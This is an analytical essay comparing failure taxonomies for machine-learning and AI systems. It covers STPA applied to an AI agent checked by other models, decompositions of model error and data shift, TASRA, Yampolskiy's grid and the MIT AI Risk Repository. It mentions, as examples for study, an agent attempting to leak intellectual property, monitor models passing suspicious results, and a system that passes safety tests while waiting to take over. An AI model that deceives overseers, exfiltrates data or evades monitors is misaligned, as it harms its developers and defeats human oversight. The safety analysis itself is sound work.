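The control structure for this case contains 14 entities. Some are AI models, including the agent and others that check its work. Others are ordinary software, such as the program that passes tasks and results between the models. The structure also includes people, such as the developer who uses the agent, an auditor who inspects suspicious results, and the team that maintains the safeguards. The diagram shows the internet outside the system's boundary.

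One control action is the safeguards team's decision to shut the agent down. The four types produce four entries, with little need for knowledge of language models:

| Type | Entry for shutting down the agent |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The team does not shut it down when a leak occurs |
| Provided | The team shuts it down when no leak has occurred |
| Wrong timing | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak |
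| Wrong duration | The team keeps it shut down long after resolving the problem |

Mylius then developed a scenario for the delayed shutdown. The team detects an attempted leak but lets the agent finish an important project under closer monitoring, because the company is under pressure from competitors. One cause is that security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers. In another scenario, a software bug prevents a command from clearing the agent's memory, and nothing in the system checks whether the memory was cleared. Mylius also found human causes, such as the assumption that an auditor's judgement will always be reliable.

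A list of the model's errors would include few of these causes, since several concern managers, procedures and missing checks. Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case for the same scenario. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. STPA made explicit several factors that the safety case would need to address to give more assurance. However, the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so its gaps are weak evidence of how STPA would compare with a serious analysis by another method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results.

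Two of the four unsafe control actions that the paper follows up are in questionable cells. The ineffective memory reset is listed under "not provided", although the software did send the command. That placement would fit the older wording in Thomas's thesis, which included commands that nobody follows, but under the Handbook's definition the ineffective reset belongs among the scenarios. A request for human review that results in approval of harmful work is listed under "provided", although sending the request was correct and the error was in the reviewer's answer. The analysis identified both problems, so the misfiling did no harm here, but it suggests that counting filled cells could give a misleading measure of coverage.

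The demonstration is also deliberately narrow. Mylius lists six losses and analyzes one, theft of intellectual property. The underlying threat model has 18 hazards, of which the paper prints four and analyzes one. Mylius chose the four unsafe control actions that lead to worked scenarios to show a range of causes, and does not claim they are the most important. A full analysis would be much larger, and Mylius expects some developers to object that STPA involves too much process for a fast-moving industry. In reply, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system. Discovering those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work, since the method breaks it into small, well-defined tasks.

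The analysis covers only the period when the agent is in use, not the development and testing of the safeguards. It also treats each AI model as a single unit. If a model that checks the agent's work had been trained on too narrow a set of examples, an analyst could record that it passed a suspicious result and that nobody caught the mistake. Finding out whether the fault lay in the examples, the training or a change in the agent's behaviour would require looking inside the model.

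## Splitting model error and data shift into exhaustive causes

STPA can treat a learned model as a single unit. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn from data, can divide that model's error into parts that always add up to the total, because the parts are defined by subtraction. Similar algebra covers changes in the data a model receives. Arithmetic guarantees these results, but they describe amounts and probabilities, and readers can easily mistake them for findings about causes.

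### Three parts of a model's error

The calculation starts with a loss, a rule that scores each answer. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0, the average loss is the error rate. Developers also choose a model class, the set of models from which training can select, such as all neural networks with a certain layout. Suppose the error rates on all the cases the model might face are as follows:

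| Model | Error rate | Increase from the row above | Name of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule, with no restriction on its form | 2% | | |
| Best model in the class | 5% | 3 points | Approximation error |
| Model in the class that best fits the training data | 9% | 4 points | Estimation error |
| Model that training actually produced | 10% | 1 point | Optimisation error |

The trained model's error is 8 points above the lowest possible, and this excess is 3 + 4 + 1. In symbols, let R be the error rate, *b* the best possible rule, *c* the best model in the class, *d* the best fit to the data and *t* the trained model. Then:

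R(*t*) − R(*b*) = [R(*c*) − R(*b*)] + [R(*d*) − R(*c*)] + [R(*t*) − R(*d*)]

R(*c*) and R(*d*) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, whatever their values.

*Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes approximation error as the loss from restricting the class of models, estimation error as the loss from fitting a sample instead of the whole population, and optimisation error as the loss from finding the best fit only approximately. The obvious remedies are a wider class, more data and longer training, but they can conflict. A wider class lowers approximation error but may contain more models that fit the training data by luck.

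Optimisation error can be negative. If developers stop training early, the model may fit the training data less closely than the best fit does but make fewer mistakes on new cases. If the trained model's error were 8%, the parts would be 3, 4 and −1 percentage points.

Theorists also use these names for parts of an upper limit on the excess, so the parts can add up to more than the actual excess. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines statistical error as the largest gap between population error and sample error for any model in the class, and measures optimisation error on the training data. The excess is at most the approximation error plus twice the statistical error plus the optimisation error. If the best fit has 3% error on the training data, the trained model has 4%, and the largest gap is 6 points, the limit is 3 + 12 + 1 = 16 points, twice the true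 excess.

The sum is exact for a given loss, distribution of cases and model class. Suppose another analyst treats the same trained model as a member of a wider class, in which the best model has 3% error and the best fit to the data has 12%. The excess is still 8 points, but the parts are now 1, 9 and −2. One analyst might ask for a more flexible model and the other for more data, even though both sums are correct. Testing is unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because it estimates only the trained model's error rate. The other three rates depend on models that the developers don't have.

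### Two ways to factor a change in the data

The population of cases often changes after release. Let *x* stand for a model's inputs and *y* for the label, the answer it should give. The joint distribution *p(x, y)* gives the probability of each combination, and it always factors like this:

*p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)*

Here *p(x)* is how common each input is, and *p(y|x)* is how likely each label is for a given input. The joint distribution is their product, so it can change only if *p(x)* changes (covariate shift), *p(y|x)* changes (concept drift or outcome shift), or both do. The three categories "only *p(x)*", "only *p(y|x)*" and "both" therefore cover every change in the joint distribution without overlapping.

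The same distribution also factors the other way:

*p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)*

Here *p(y)* is how common each label is, and *p(x|y)* is how inputs are distributed among cases with a given label. This split also gives three exhaustive cells, but they don't match the first three.

Consider a medical test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of people with a disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of people without it. The prevalence of the disease rises from 10% to 30%, and the test stays exactly as good as it was. Among 1,000 people:

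| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, positive tests | 90 | 270 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, positive tests | 90 | 70 |
| All positive tests | 180 (18%) | 340 (34%) |
| Share of positive tests that are correct | 50% | 79% |

In the second factoring, only *p(y)* has changed. In the first, where *x* is the test result, both factors have changed, because positive results are more common and each one is more likely to mean disease. An analyst who had only the first factoring might look for separate causes for these two changes, even though the epidemic caused both.

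The second factoring isn't always the simpler one. Suppose older patients have a 20% risk of some illness and younger ones 5%, and a clinic's share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%. In the first factoring, only *p(x)* has changed. In the second, both factors have changed, since prevalence has risen from 8% to 14% and the share of ill patients who are older has risen from 50% to 86%. We can't tell from either formula whether the change began with the disease or with the clinic's patients.

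A shift also belongs to a cell whether or not it does harm. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), images from two outside sites differed greatly from those at the original site, but the model's accuracy score fell substantially at only one of them, by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a controlled test reported in *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), researchers altered the training data and measured accuracy on an unaltered test set. Changing the proportions of the labels lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding noise to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points at one noise level and caused severe, erratic failures at a somewhat higher level.

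### One drop, several correct sums

To learn how much each kind of shift contributes to a drop in performance, an analyst can change one factor at a time. The answer can depend on which one changes first. Suppose a model serves two groups of customers:

| | Group A | Group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share of customers | 80% | 20% | |
| New share of customers | 50% | 50% | |
| Old error rate | 10% | 20% | 12% |
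| New error rate, after *p(y\|x)* changes | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The error has risen by 13 points, from 12% to 25%. If the analyst first changes the mix of customers and keeps the old error rates, the overall error rises to 15%, so the mix accounts for 3 points and the changed relationship for 10. If the analyst first changes the error rates, the overall error rises to 16%, so the relationship accounts for 4 points and the mix for 9. The two changes together add 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the analyst attributes those 6 points to whichever change comes second.

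*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the change using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be introduced. In this example, it would assign 6 points to the mix and 7 to the relationship. The division is fair, but no experiment would show that the mix in fact caused 6 points.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with another complication. They study a model that predicts whether people have jobs, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Nobody can compare the model's performance on the same kind of person in both states if that kind of person lives in only one of them. They therefore construct a shared population, weighted towards people who are common in both,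 and split the 9-point drop into three steps:

| Step | What a large term suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to the shared population | Maryland has more of the people the model already found hard | Give such people more weight in training |
| Old relationship to new, within the shared population | Similar people have different chances of having a job | Collect new labels or add inputs |
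| Shared population to Maryland | The model does badly on people who were rare in West Virginia | Survey those groups |

The steps always add up to the full drop. However, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that many shared populations would work, and that the division between the first and last steps can be somewhat arbitrary. They report that their practical conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of shared population.

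*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) sets a fixed order of checks for credit-scoring models. A validator checks for chance variation, a change in the mix of products, and covariate shift, in that order, and treats any remaining decline in the KS statistic as consistent with drift in the model. Validators who use the same order will get comparable answers, which matters to regulators. But the remaining decline could also come from an untested cause, such as a change in how a bank records defaults, which the procedure would group with model drift. Wang tested the procedure on simulations, not on a bank's records.

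### Real drops in performance

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans, uses a score to flag patients at risk of death or a hospital stay within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tracked the score's performance in more than 5 million veterans a year. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of flagged patients who went on to have one of these outcomes fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Over the same period, the share of all patients who had one fell from 3.76% to 2.97%.

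Their yearly figures allow a rough split using the second factoring. In 2016, the score flagged about 48.4% of the patients who had an outcome and 8.5% of those who didn't. Applying these rates to the 2020 prevalence gives a precision of 14.9%, so the fall in prevalence accounts for about 3.4 points of the 4-point drop in precision. The rest may not need a separate cause, because the score flags the top tenth of patients every year. When fewer patients have an outcome, more of the flags go to patients who don't. Holding both the sensitivity and the number of flags at their 2016 levels gives a precision of 14.4%, almost exactly the observed figure.

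Kolla and colleagues describe several groups of inputs, such as laboratory results and use of health care, as significant contributors to the drift. But retraining the score without those inputs did not reduce the drift, which fits the prevalence explanation better. The fall in prevalence also needs explaining. The veterans may have been healthier, or they may have been just as sick but admitted to hospital less often during the pandemic.

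A fall in prevalence can also be mistaken for the cause of a fall in performance. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports a model whose AUROC fell from 0.924 on data from 2020 to 2023 to 0.586 on 60 cases from 2024, while the prevalence of drug resistance fell from 75.7% to 37.6%. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It depends only on *p(x|y)*, so a change in prevalence alone can't lower it. Either resistant and non-resistant cases had come to look different, or the earlier score was too high.

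Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use statistical tests to look for subgroups on which a model performs much worse after a shift. One model predicted which people had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 13.7% when they moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana, and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and for demographic inputs raised its AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 for ordinary retraining, although the margins of error overlap.

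Their other case resembles the medical test. A model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital lost 6.1% of its accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mostly disadvantaged patients. The number of emergency visits was the input that best explained both the covariate shift and the outcome shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently, so a single data-processing error had appeared in both cells. After they corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

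Someone had to inspect the extraction procedure to discover this. A statistical method can even favour a wrong explanation. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) warns that some earlier measures can assign high importance to a supposed shift that contradicts the true causal structure.

### When the records change and the world does not

Data-processing errors are hard to place because *x* can mean either the facts about a person or what the database records about them. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish these meanings in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Inactive listeners are more likely to leave, so a real fall in listening raises the number of departures. But recorded listening can also fall because the software fails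 to match users with their activity and fills in zeros.

In the second case, many users whose recorded activity is zero still listen every day and have no intention of leaving. Both *p(x)* and *p(y|x)* have changed in the recorded data, though neither has changed for the real listeners. Retraining might help if behaviour has changed, but a broken match requires fixing the software.

Leest and colleagues simulated both problems on a public dataset and tried to estimate the model's performance without new labels. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. One estimation method assumes that the users have changed, and another assumes that only the records have. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

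| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Assume the users changed | Assume only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming that nothing had happened when the assumption was wrong or both problems occurred together. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the data-processing steps, since the recorded distribution can't show which mechanism changed.

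### Reliability and robustness

In *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025) attribute failure to a lack of either reliability or robustness. They aim to define both from first principles and connect them to engineering practice.

Common definitions of reliability and robustness show how hard the two are to separate. According to *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. CSET points out that these definitions don't specify what "as required" means or which circumstances matter.

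Asking whether a failure happened within the conditions that the developers specified could turn the pair into an exhaustive division. A failure within those conditions means the model was unreliable, and a failure outside them means it wasn't robust. Every failure then has exactly one cause, provided that the developers have specified the conditions completely.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a network that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Suppose the network misses a sign in fog. This is a robustness failure if the engineers left fog out of the specified conditions, but the same miss becomes a reliability failure if they add it. Pai simply treats every incorrect response as a failure, and defines the probability of failure by how often the inputs that cause one occur.

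The diagnosis also depends on whether the specified conditions only list the possible inputs or also state how often each one occurs. Suppose the network gets 1% of daytime pictures wrong and 20% of night ones. If the share of night pictures rises from 10% to 40%, its overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 8.6%. Under a specification that only lists inputs, every picture is still covered, so the network seems unreliable. But if the specification also gave the share of night pictures as 10%, conditions at the airport no longer match it, and the network seems to lack robustness.

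Other researchers treat robustness as one aspect of reliability rather than an alternative to it. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, evaluate reliability through five properties, two of which are kinds of robustness. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, consider robustness too narrow to cover problems such as the misuse of a model.

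The division into model error and data shift may also leave out specification failures, in which developers ask for the wrong thing. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* lists these alongside robustness and assurance failures. A system can do exactly what its developers required, in every condition they named, and still cause harm.

### Failures with no term in the sum

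The error decomposition has the same limit, because it takes the loss as given. Suppose one pedestrian detector misses 4 people and raises 4 false alarms, while another misses 1 person and raises 12 false alarms. The first is better if the loss counts every mistake equally, with a loss of 8 against 13, but the second is better if a missed person is ten times as bad as a false alarm, with a loss of 22 against 44. A model can have no excess error under the equal loss and still be the wrong one to put in a car, much like the collision-avoiding drone that took the best action according to its reward.

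Whether a model appears to have declined can depend on the measure used. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital in Western Australia will admit. They built it on data from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Some of that increase was to be expected, since the earlier figure came from the data used to build the model. Still, someone who looked only at AUROC would miss the problem with the bed forecasts.

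Wrong labels are harder to detect. Suppose annotators consistently label people in wheelchairs as "other objects" in both the training and test data. The recorded *p(y|x)* then includes their mistake, so a model that copies it perfectly has no measured error, and one that correctly recognises these people as pedestrians appears to be wrong. Leest and colleagues distinguish true labels from recorded ones, but leave recording errors out of their analysis because these affect only measured performance. That is reasonable for an already trained model, but wrong labels in the training data can damage the model itself.

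The 2% at the top of the error table hides some problems. Saria and Subbaswamy give the example of predicting behavioural traits from pictures of faces. If the pictures don't contain the necessary information, even the best possible rule will do little better than guessing. A trained model could match that rule, and so have an excess error of zero, but still be unfit for use.

Saria and Subbaswamy also list poor reporting, which can lead people to use a model for something other than its intended purpose. For example, a hospital might use a model built to forecast demand for beds to decide which patients to admit. On the first day, the model's error and the distribution of patients might both be unchanged. Later, staff would admit more of the patients whose admission the model predicted, which might improve its measured accuracy.

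## Decision trees and residual categories: TASRA and the MIT causal taxonomy

Some taxonomies cover the misuse of a model, such as a hospital using a bed forecast to choose its patients, by asking who acted and what they intended. Critch and Russell (2023) do this in *TASRA* with a decision tree they call exhaustive. The tree classifies harm to whole societies, so it does not cover a single car that fails to detect a pedestrian, and it will be of little help to an engineer looking for the fault in a detector.

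### Borrowing from fault trees

In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an event they want to avoid and work backwards to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives main engine failure as an example of such an event. Critch and Russell describe each branch of a fault tree as a test of some condition, such as whether a subsystem is working. They argue that if the branches at every node are logically exhaustive, the leaves must cover every possible case. In a post announcing TASRA, Critch (2023) wrote that he hoped the paper would persuade people outside the field that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

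The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* warns that a fault tree does not model all possible causes of failure, only those the analyst considers realistic. For example, an engineer who lists a broken pump, a closed valve and a power cut as the causes of an empty tank may have forgotten a leak. A yes-or-no question avoids this gap because "no" covers every case that "yes" does not. Critch and Russell use only yes-or-no questions, so their tree has a better claim to be exhaustive than most of the fault trees that inspired it.

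The tree begins with the condition that AI technology has brought about harm at a societal scale. It then asks five questions, and an analyst stops at the first "no":

| Question | If the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
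| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, made to train a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | An email assistant learns to make its users afraid of offending one another |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
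| Are they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Terrorists build an AI system for an attack |

If all five answers are yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization, which includes the use of AI in war. The stock market example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which, according to Critch and Russell, cut the value of US shares by more than $1 trillion in minutes before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

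Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, which the tree reduces to six types. Type 1 covers 16 combinations, Type 2 eight, Type 3 four, Type 4 two, and Types 5 and 6 one each. Most of this merging is reasonable, since a group that doesn't exist can't have intentions. But some of it discards real differences. The tree separates states from other actors only when there is intent to harm, so a tax office and a start-up both belong to Type 3 if their products do unexpected damage, although voters can influence the tax office and customers the start-up.

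### A useless tree and a productive hedge

Critch and Russell note that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful. For example, sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would give every harm exactly one place, but nobody would learn anything about its cause or prevention. They consider a taxonomy useful only to the extent that it helps people find new risks or helpful interventions. They based their tree on accountability because it bears on where to look for risks and which policies might work.

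This distinction also answers a common objection to complete lists. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid et al., 2024) reports that the United Nations' AI advisory body called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". Critch and Russell's tree doesn't list the risks. It will have a type for a harm that nobody has imagined yet, though the tree of prime dates would too.

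Their other reservation concerns Type 1. Types 2 to 6 all depend on what "the creators" expect or intend, and a decision tree is guaranteed to classify a case only if its questions have answers for that case. If a hundred companies built the relevant systems for a hundred different reasons, there may be no shared intention to ask about. The tree's first question assigns such cases to Type 1, before any question about intent comes up. Critch and Russell therefore describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive.

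The hedge covers creators who belong to no common group, but a single group can also be divided. In Critch and Russell's story for Type 4, some employees of the fictional company X-corp worry that its automated testing harms users, while the company finds no convenient time to change a profitable strategy. If the engineers expected harm and the directors didn't, the tree would give an analyst no rule for deciding whose expectations count as the company's, or whether to treat the company as not unified and classify the harm as Type 1.

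Although Type 1 is a residual category, it may be the best part of the tree by Critch and Russell's own test of usefulness. They give it more space than any other type, and one of its stories describes a risk that an analysis of single systems could easily miss. In their story, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with each other. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs no people and uses up farmland and drinking water. No single company causes the disaster, so Critch and Russell argue that auditing individual companies would not be enough, and that some institution would have to monitor the combined effects of algorithms worldwide.

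### What was missing from Yampolskiy's grid

Critch and Russell compare their tree with an earlier scheme. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, crossed two stages with four causes to classify how an AI system could become dangerous. Some of the examples are speculative:

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A saboteur alters the software | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | People extract a complete AI from an alien signal | A self-improving system develops goals of its own |
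| After deployment | A hacker makes a system maximise cancer cases instead of cures | A system misinterprets a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit that keeps the system friendly | A system passes every safety test while waiting to take over |

Critch and Russell call this taxonomy useful but non-exhaustive, because it presumes that the creators of an AI system have a unified intention. They write that there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" when several systems with different objectives are involved.

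The flash crash is a good test of this criticism. Nobody intended it, and each trading program may have worked as its designers meant it to, so neither "on purpose" nor "by mistake" fits well. It might belong in the environment column, which Yampolskiy describes as holding miscellaneous cases related to a system's surroundings, because each program's surroundings included all the others. Yampolskiy also notes that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe, but does so in the cell for independent causes after deployment, which is mainly about self-improving superhuman systems.

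With effort, an analyst can find a cell for the flash crash, and perhaps two. The criticism is still sound, because the grid sorts individual AI systems by how they became dangerous, and the danger in the crash came from a combination of systems, perhaps none of which was dangerous alone. Adding a fifth cause wouldn't fix this unless the analyst could also enter a group of systems as a single item.

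Yampolskiy didn't claim that the taxonomy was complete. He set out to classify "a number of circumstances", and accepted in the conclusion that most of the problems could appear in several categories. He also acknowledged that dangerous properties can enter at both stages, and that the line between them is very blurry for a system that keeps improving itself. But a neat grid can easily give the impression of completeness, and *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes the framework as aiming to cover all paths to dangerous systems.

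### Criminals with somebody else's drones

Critch and Russell's own tree is hard to apply when the person who does the harm didn't create the technology. Suppose a company sells software that flies delivery drones. Its managers expect the product to change how cities work, but they also recognise a substantial risk that criminals will misuse it, so they add safeguards before release. A gang gets around the safeguards, loads the drones with explosives and attacks several cities.

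One company created the software and expected both a major impact and a substantial risk, so the first three answers are yes. The fourth is no because the company didn't intend to harm anyone, which makes the harm Type 4, willful indifference.

That label leaves out the gang, because every question in the tree is about the creators. It is also unfair to the company, because it depends on whether the creators foresaw a risk, not on what they did about it. A firm that spent millions on safeguards gets the same label as one that ignored every warning. The same attack by the gang would get the milder label of Type 3 if the firm hadn't thought about misuse at all, and Type 2 if the software had been a research prototype that nobody expected to matter.

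Critch and Russell's discussion of the types doesn't follow the tree here. They illustrate Type 5 with almost this example, a delivery drone algorithm repurposed to carry explosive charges. An analyst could reconcile the two by treating the gang as the creators of a new, modified system. The tree then leads to Type 5, because the gang intends harm and isn't a state. This is less convincing if the gang changes nothing and only enters new destinations.

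The choice matters because the two types have different remedies. For Type 4, Critch and Russell recommend industry norms, outside audits, and AI systems that auditors can understand. For Type 5, they suggest adding a check that blocks unacceptable uses, then scrambling the program's code so that a hacker can't remove it. They acknowledge that the most rigorous scrambling methods are too inefficient to be practical. Someone trying to stop the next gang would still want to read about those methods, but following the tree would lead them to the section on audits.

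A later tree avoids this problem by classifying intentional events by who had the intent. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify events in which AI contributes to the death of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether the event resulted from an intent to kill. If it did, they ask whether the intent belonged to states, institutions, individuals or an AI system. An attack by a gang would go under individuals, whoever made the drones. The tree also has a category for an AI's own intent, which *TASRA* lacks.

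Critch and Tsimerman call the five resulting categories exhaustive. Because a scenario may fit more than one, they suggest assigning it to the first category it matches. This rule puts each scenario in one category, but which one depends on the order of the list. In their story about institutions, a robotics company releases a lethal pathogen, but only after governments have used military force against companies like it. States come before institutions on the list, so the rule arguably moves the story out of the category it is supposed to illustrate.

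The rule doesn't help with gaps either. Critch and Tsimerman describe "individuals" as a relatively small group that is neither a state nor a large institution. A violent movement with millions of followers and no organisation would have no obvious place unless "individuals" is read broadly enough to include it. They also exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, but they say so, and the exclusion limits the domain without leaving a gap in the tree.

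### Three dimensions with an "other" on each

An easier way to make a scheme complete is to add a category for everything else. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. It sorts them by type of harm in one taxonomy and by cause in another. The causal taxonomy began as Yampolskiy's grid, which the researchers revised as they tried to fit risks into it.

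The final version has three dimensions. Entity records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, intent records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each dimension also has the value "other", so the grid has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. The latest figures, from March 2026, are:

| Dimension | First value | Second value | "Other" |
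|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human: 38% | AI: 42% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional: 35% | Unintentional: 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment: 13% | After deployment: 62% | 25% |

The main text of the paper gives 21% for "other" on entity, presumably because of rounding or a slightly different count.

This grid handles the gang better than *TASRA* does. People deliberately misused a finished product, so the risk is classified as human, intentional and after deployment. That cell holds 18% of the risks, more than any other. However, the grid leaves out the company that sold the drones, just as the tree left out the gang.

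Because every dimension includes an "other" value, the crossing theorem from the first section applies almost automatically, and ensuring completeness required no knowledge of AI. A grid whose only values were "caused by lightning" and "other" would be equally complete, with nearly every risk under "other".

How much a scheme relies on "other" is therefore a better guide to its quality than whether it is complete. Adding up the cells in the researchers' table shows that only about half of the coded risks have a definite value on all three dimensions. The rest are "other" on at least one. Of all coded risks, 8% are "other" on all three, so the taxonomy records only that somebody listed them.

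The researchers coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries. They left out 136 because the descriptions didn't give enough information about entity, intent or timing, and others for reasons such as not fitting their definition of a risk. But "other" already covers unspecified causes, so the 136 arguably belong there. Including them would raise the share of "other" on intent from 30% to about 36%.

### What goes into "other"

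A large residual category can mean that the named values miss something common, or that people described the risks vaguely. The Repository seems to have both problems.

The 8% figure suggests that vague wording accounts for some of the "other" codes. If the three dimensions were independent, only about 1.5% of risks would be "other" on all three (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25). The actual share is more than five times that, probably because a vague description leaves out the cause, the intent and the timing together. The researchers made this more likely by coding each risk as originally worded, without guessing what was meant. That was a sensible way to avoid misrepresenting the sources, but it means the grid partly measures how carefully people write.

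The kinds of risk that end up in "other" suggest that the named values are also too narrow. On entity, 50% of risks to human agency and autonomy, such as people handing important decisions to machines, are "other", compared with only 3% of risks from dangerous AI capabilities. When a person gradually stops making decisions and a system makes them instead, it is hard to say which of them caused the loss of autonomy, because it takes both. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between people and AI, and that assigning them to one or the other is a simplification.

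Timing has a similar problem. Generative models consume electricity and water during both training and use, so their environmental impact is coded "other" even when the description is clear. A risk whose author never mentioned timing gets the same code. The first entry needs a category that covers both stages and the second needs a description that specifies timing, but readers can't distinguish the two from the code "other" alone.

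An early version of the MIT causal taxonomy had separate values for "both" and "unclear" on each dimension, as well as "environmental" on intent, which made 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations. The researchers merged these values into "other" because most clearly specified risks fitted one of the two main values on each dimension. This made the scheme simpler to use, which is probably worth the lost detail for someone searching a database, but not for someone trying to find out what the taxonomy lacks, because the entries that could show this are now mixed with ones that are merely vague.

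The percentages also depend on the coders. One person coded each risk, with team discussion where necessary, and the researchers have not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. The wording of a risk can change its value even when the fault is the same. For the pedestrian detector trained on daytime photographs, "the system fails at night" would be coded as caused by AI, but "the developers chose poor training data" as caused by humans. Of the risks that the Repository lists under lack of capability or robustness, 66% have AI as the cause and 18% have humans. The grid describes how people have written about risks to individuals and society, so these figures don't show that machines cause most such failures, and the grid doesn't identify which component is at fault.

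A low share of "other" can be misleading too. In the Repository's table of coded documents, *TASRA* has risks under both human and AI, but none under "other" on entity. Yet one of its six types is for risks where nobody in particular may be accountable. The causal taxonomy records what kind of entity caused a risk but not how many were involved, so a hundred companies with no common plan count as "human", just as one company does. The production web can therefore be coded as human or AI, and a reader who looked for gaps only under "other" would miss it.

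## Failure grids for AI agents and language-model services

To repair an AI agent, an engineer needs to know which part to change, and a code such as "human" or "AI" is too coarse to identify it. Three taxonomies from 2026 divide agents and the services behind them more finely. Their claims about completeness are quite different.

### Five layers, loud or silent

Many companies send requests to language models through a gateway, a program that chooses among several model providers, limits how many requests each customer can make, and switches providers when one fails. Pandey and Singh's *Failure Atlas* (2026) classifies gateway failures by the layer where they begin and by whether anyone is likely to notice them. A loud failure produces an error code, a crash or some other signal that ordinary monitoring picks up. A silent failure returns a success code and passes every health check, but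 the content is wrong.

| Layer | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Network and transport | One slow call freezes all other requests | |
| Streaming and protocol | | The gateway gives several tool calls the same number, so their arguments run together |
| State and session | | Simultaneous requests overwrite each other's conversation history |
| Model behaviour | | |
| Governance and cost | A counter of active requests never goes back down after errors, and locks customers out; agents retry in step and overload a provider | |

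Pandey and Singh want the grid to be complete enough that an engineer with a new bug can find the right cell "without forcing the classification". They also want the cell to suggest where to look for the cause. They therefore draw the boundaries between layers where the mechanism, the owner of the code and the remedy change together.

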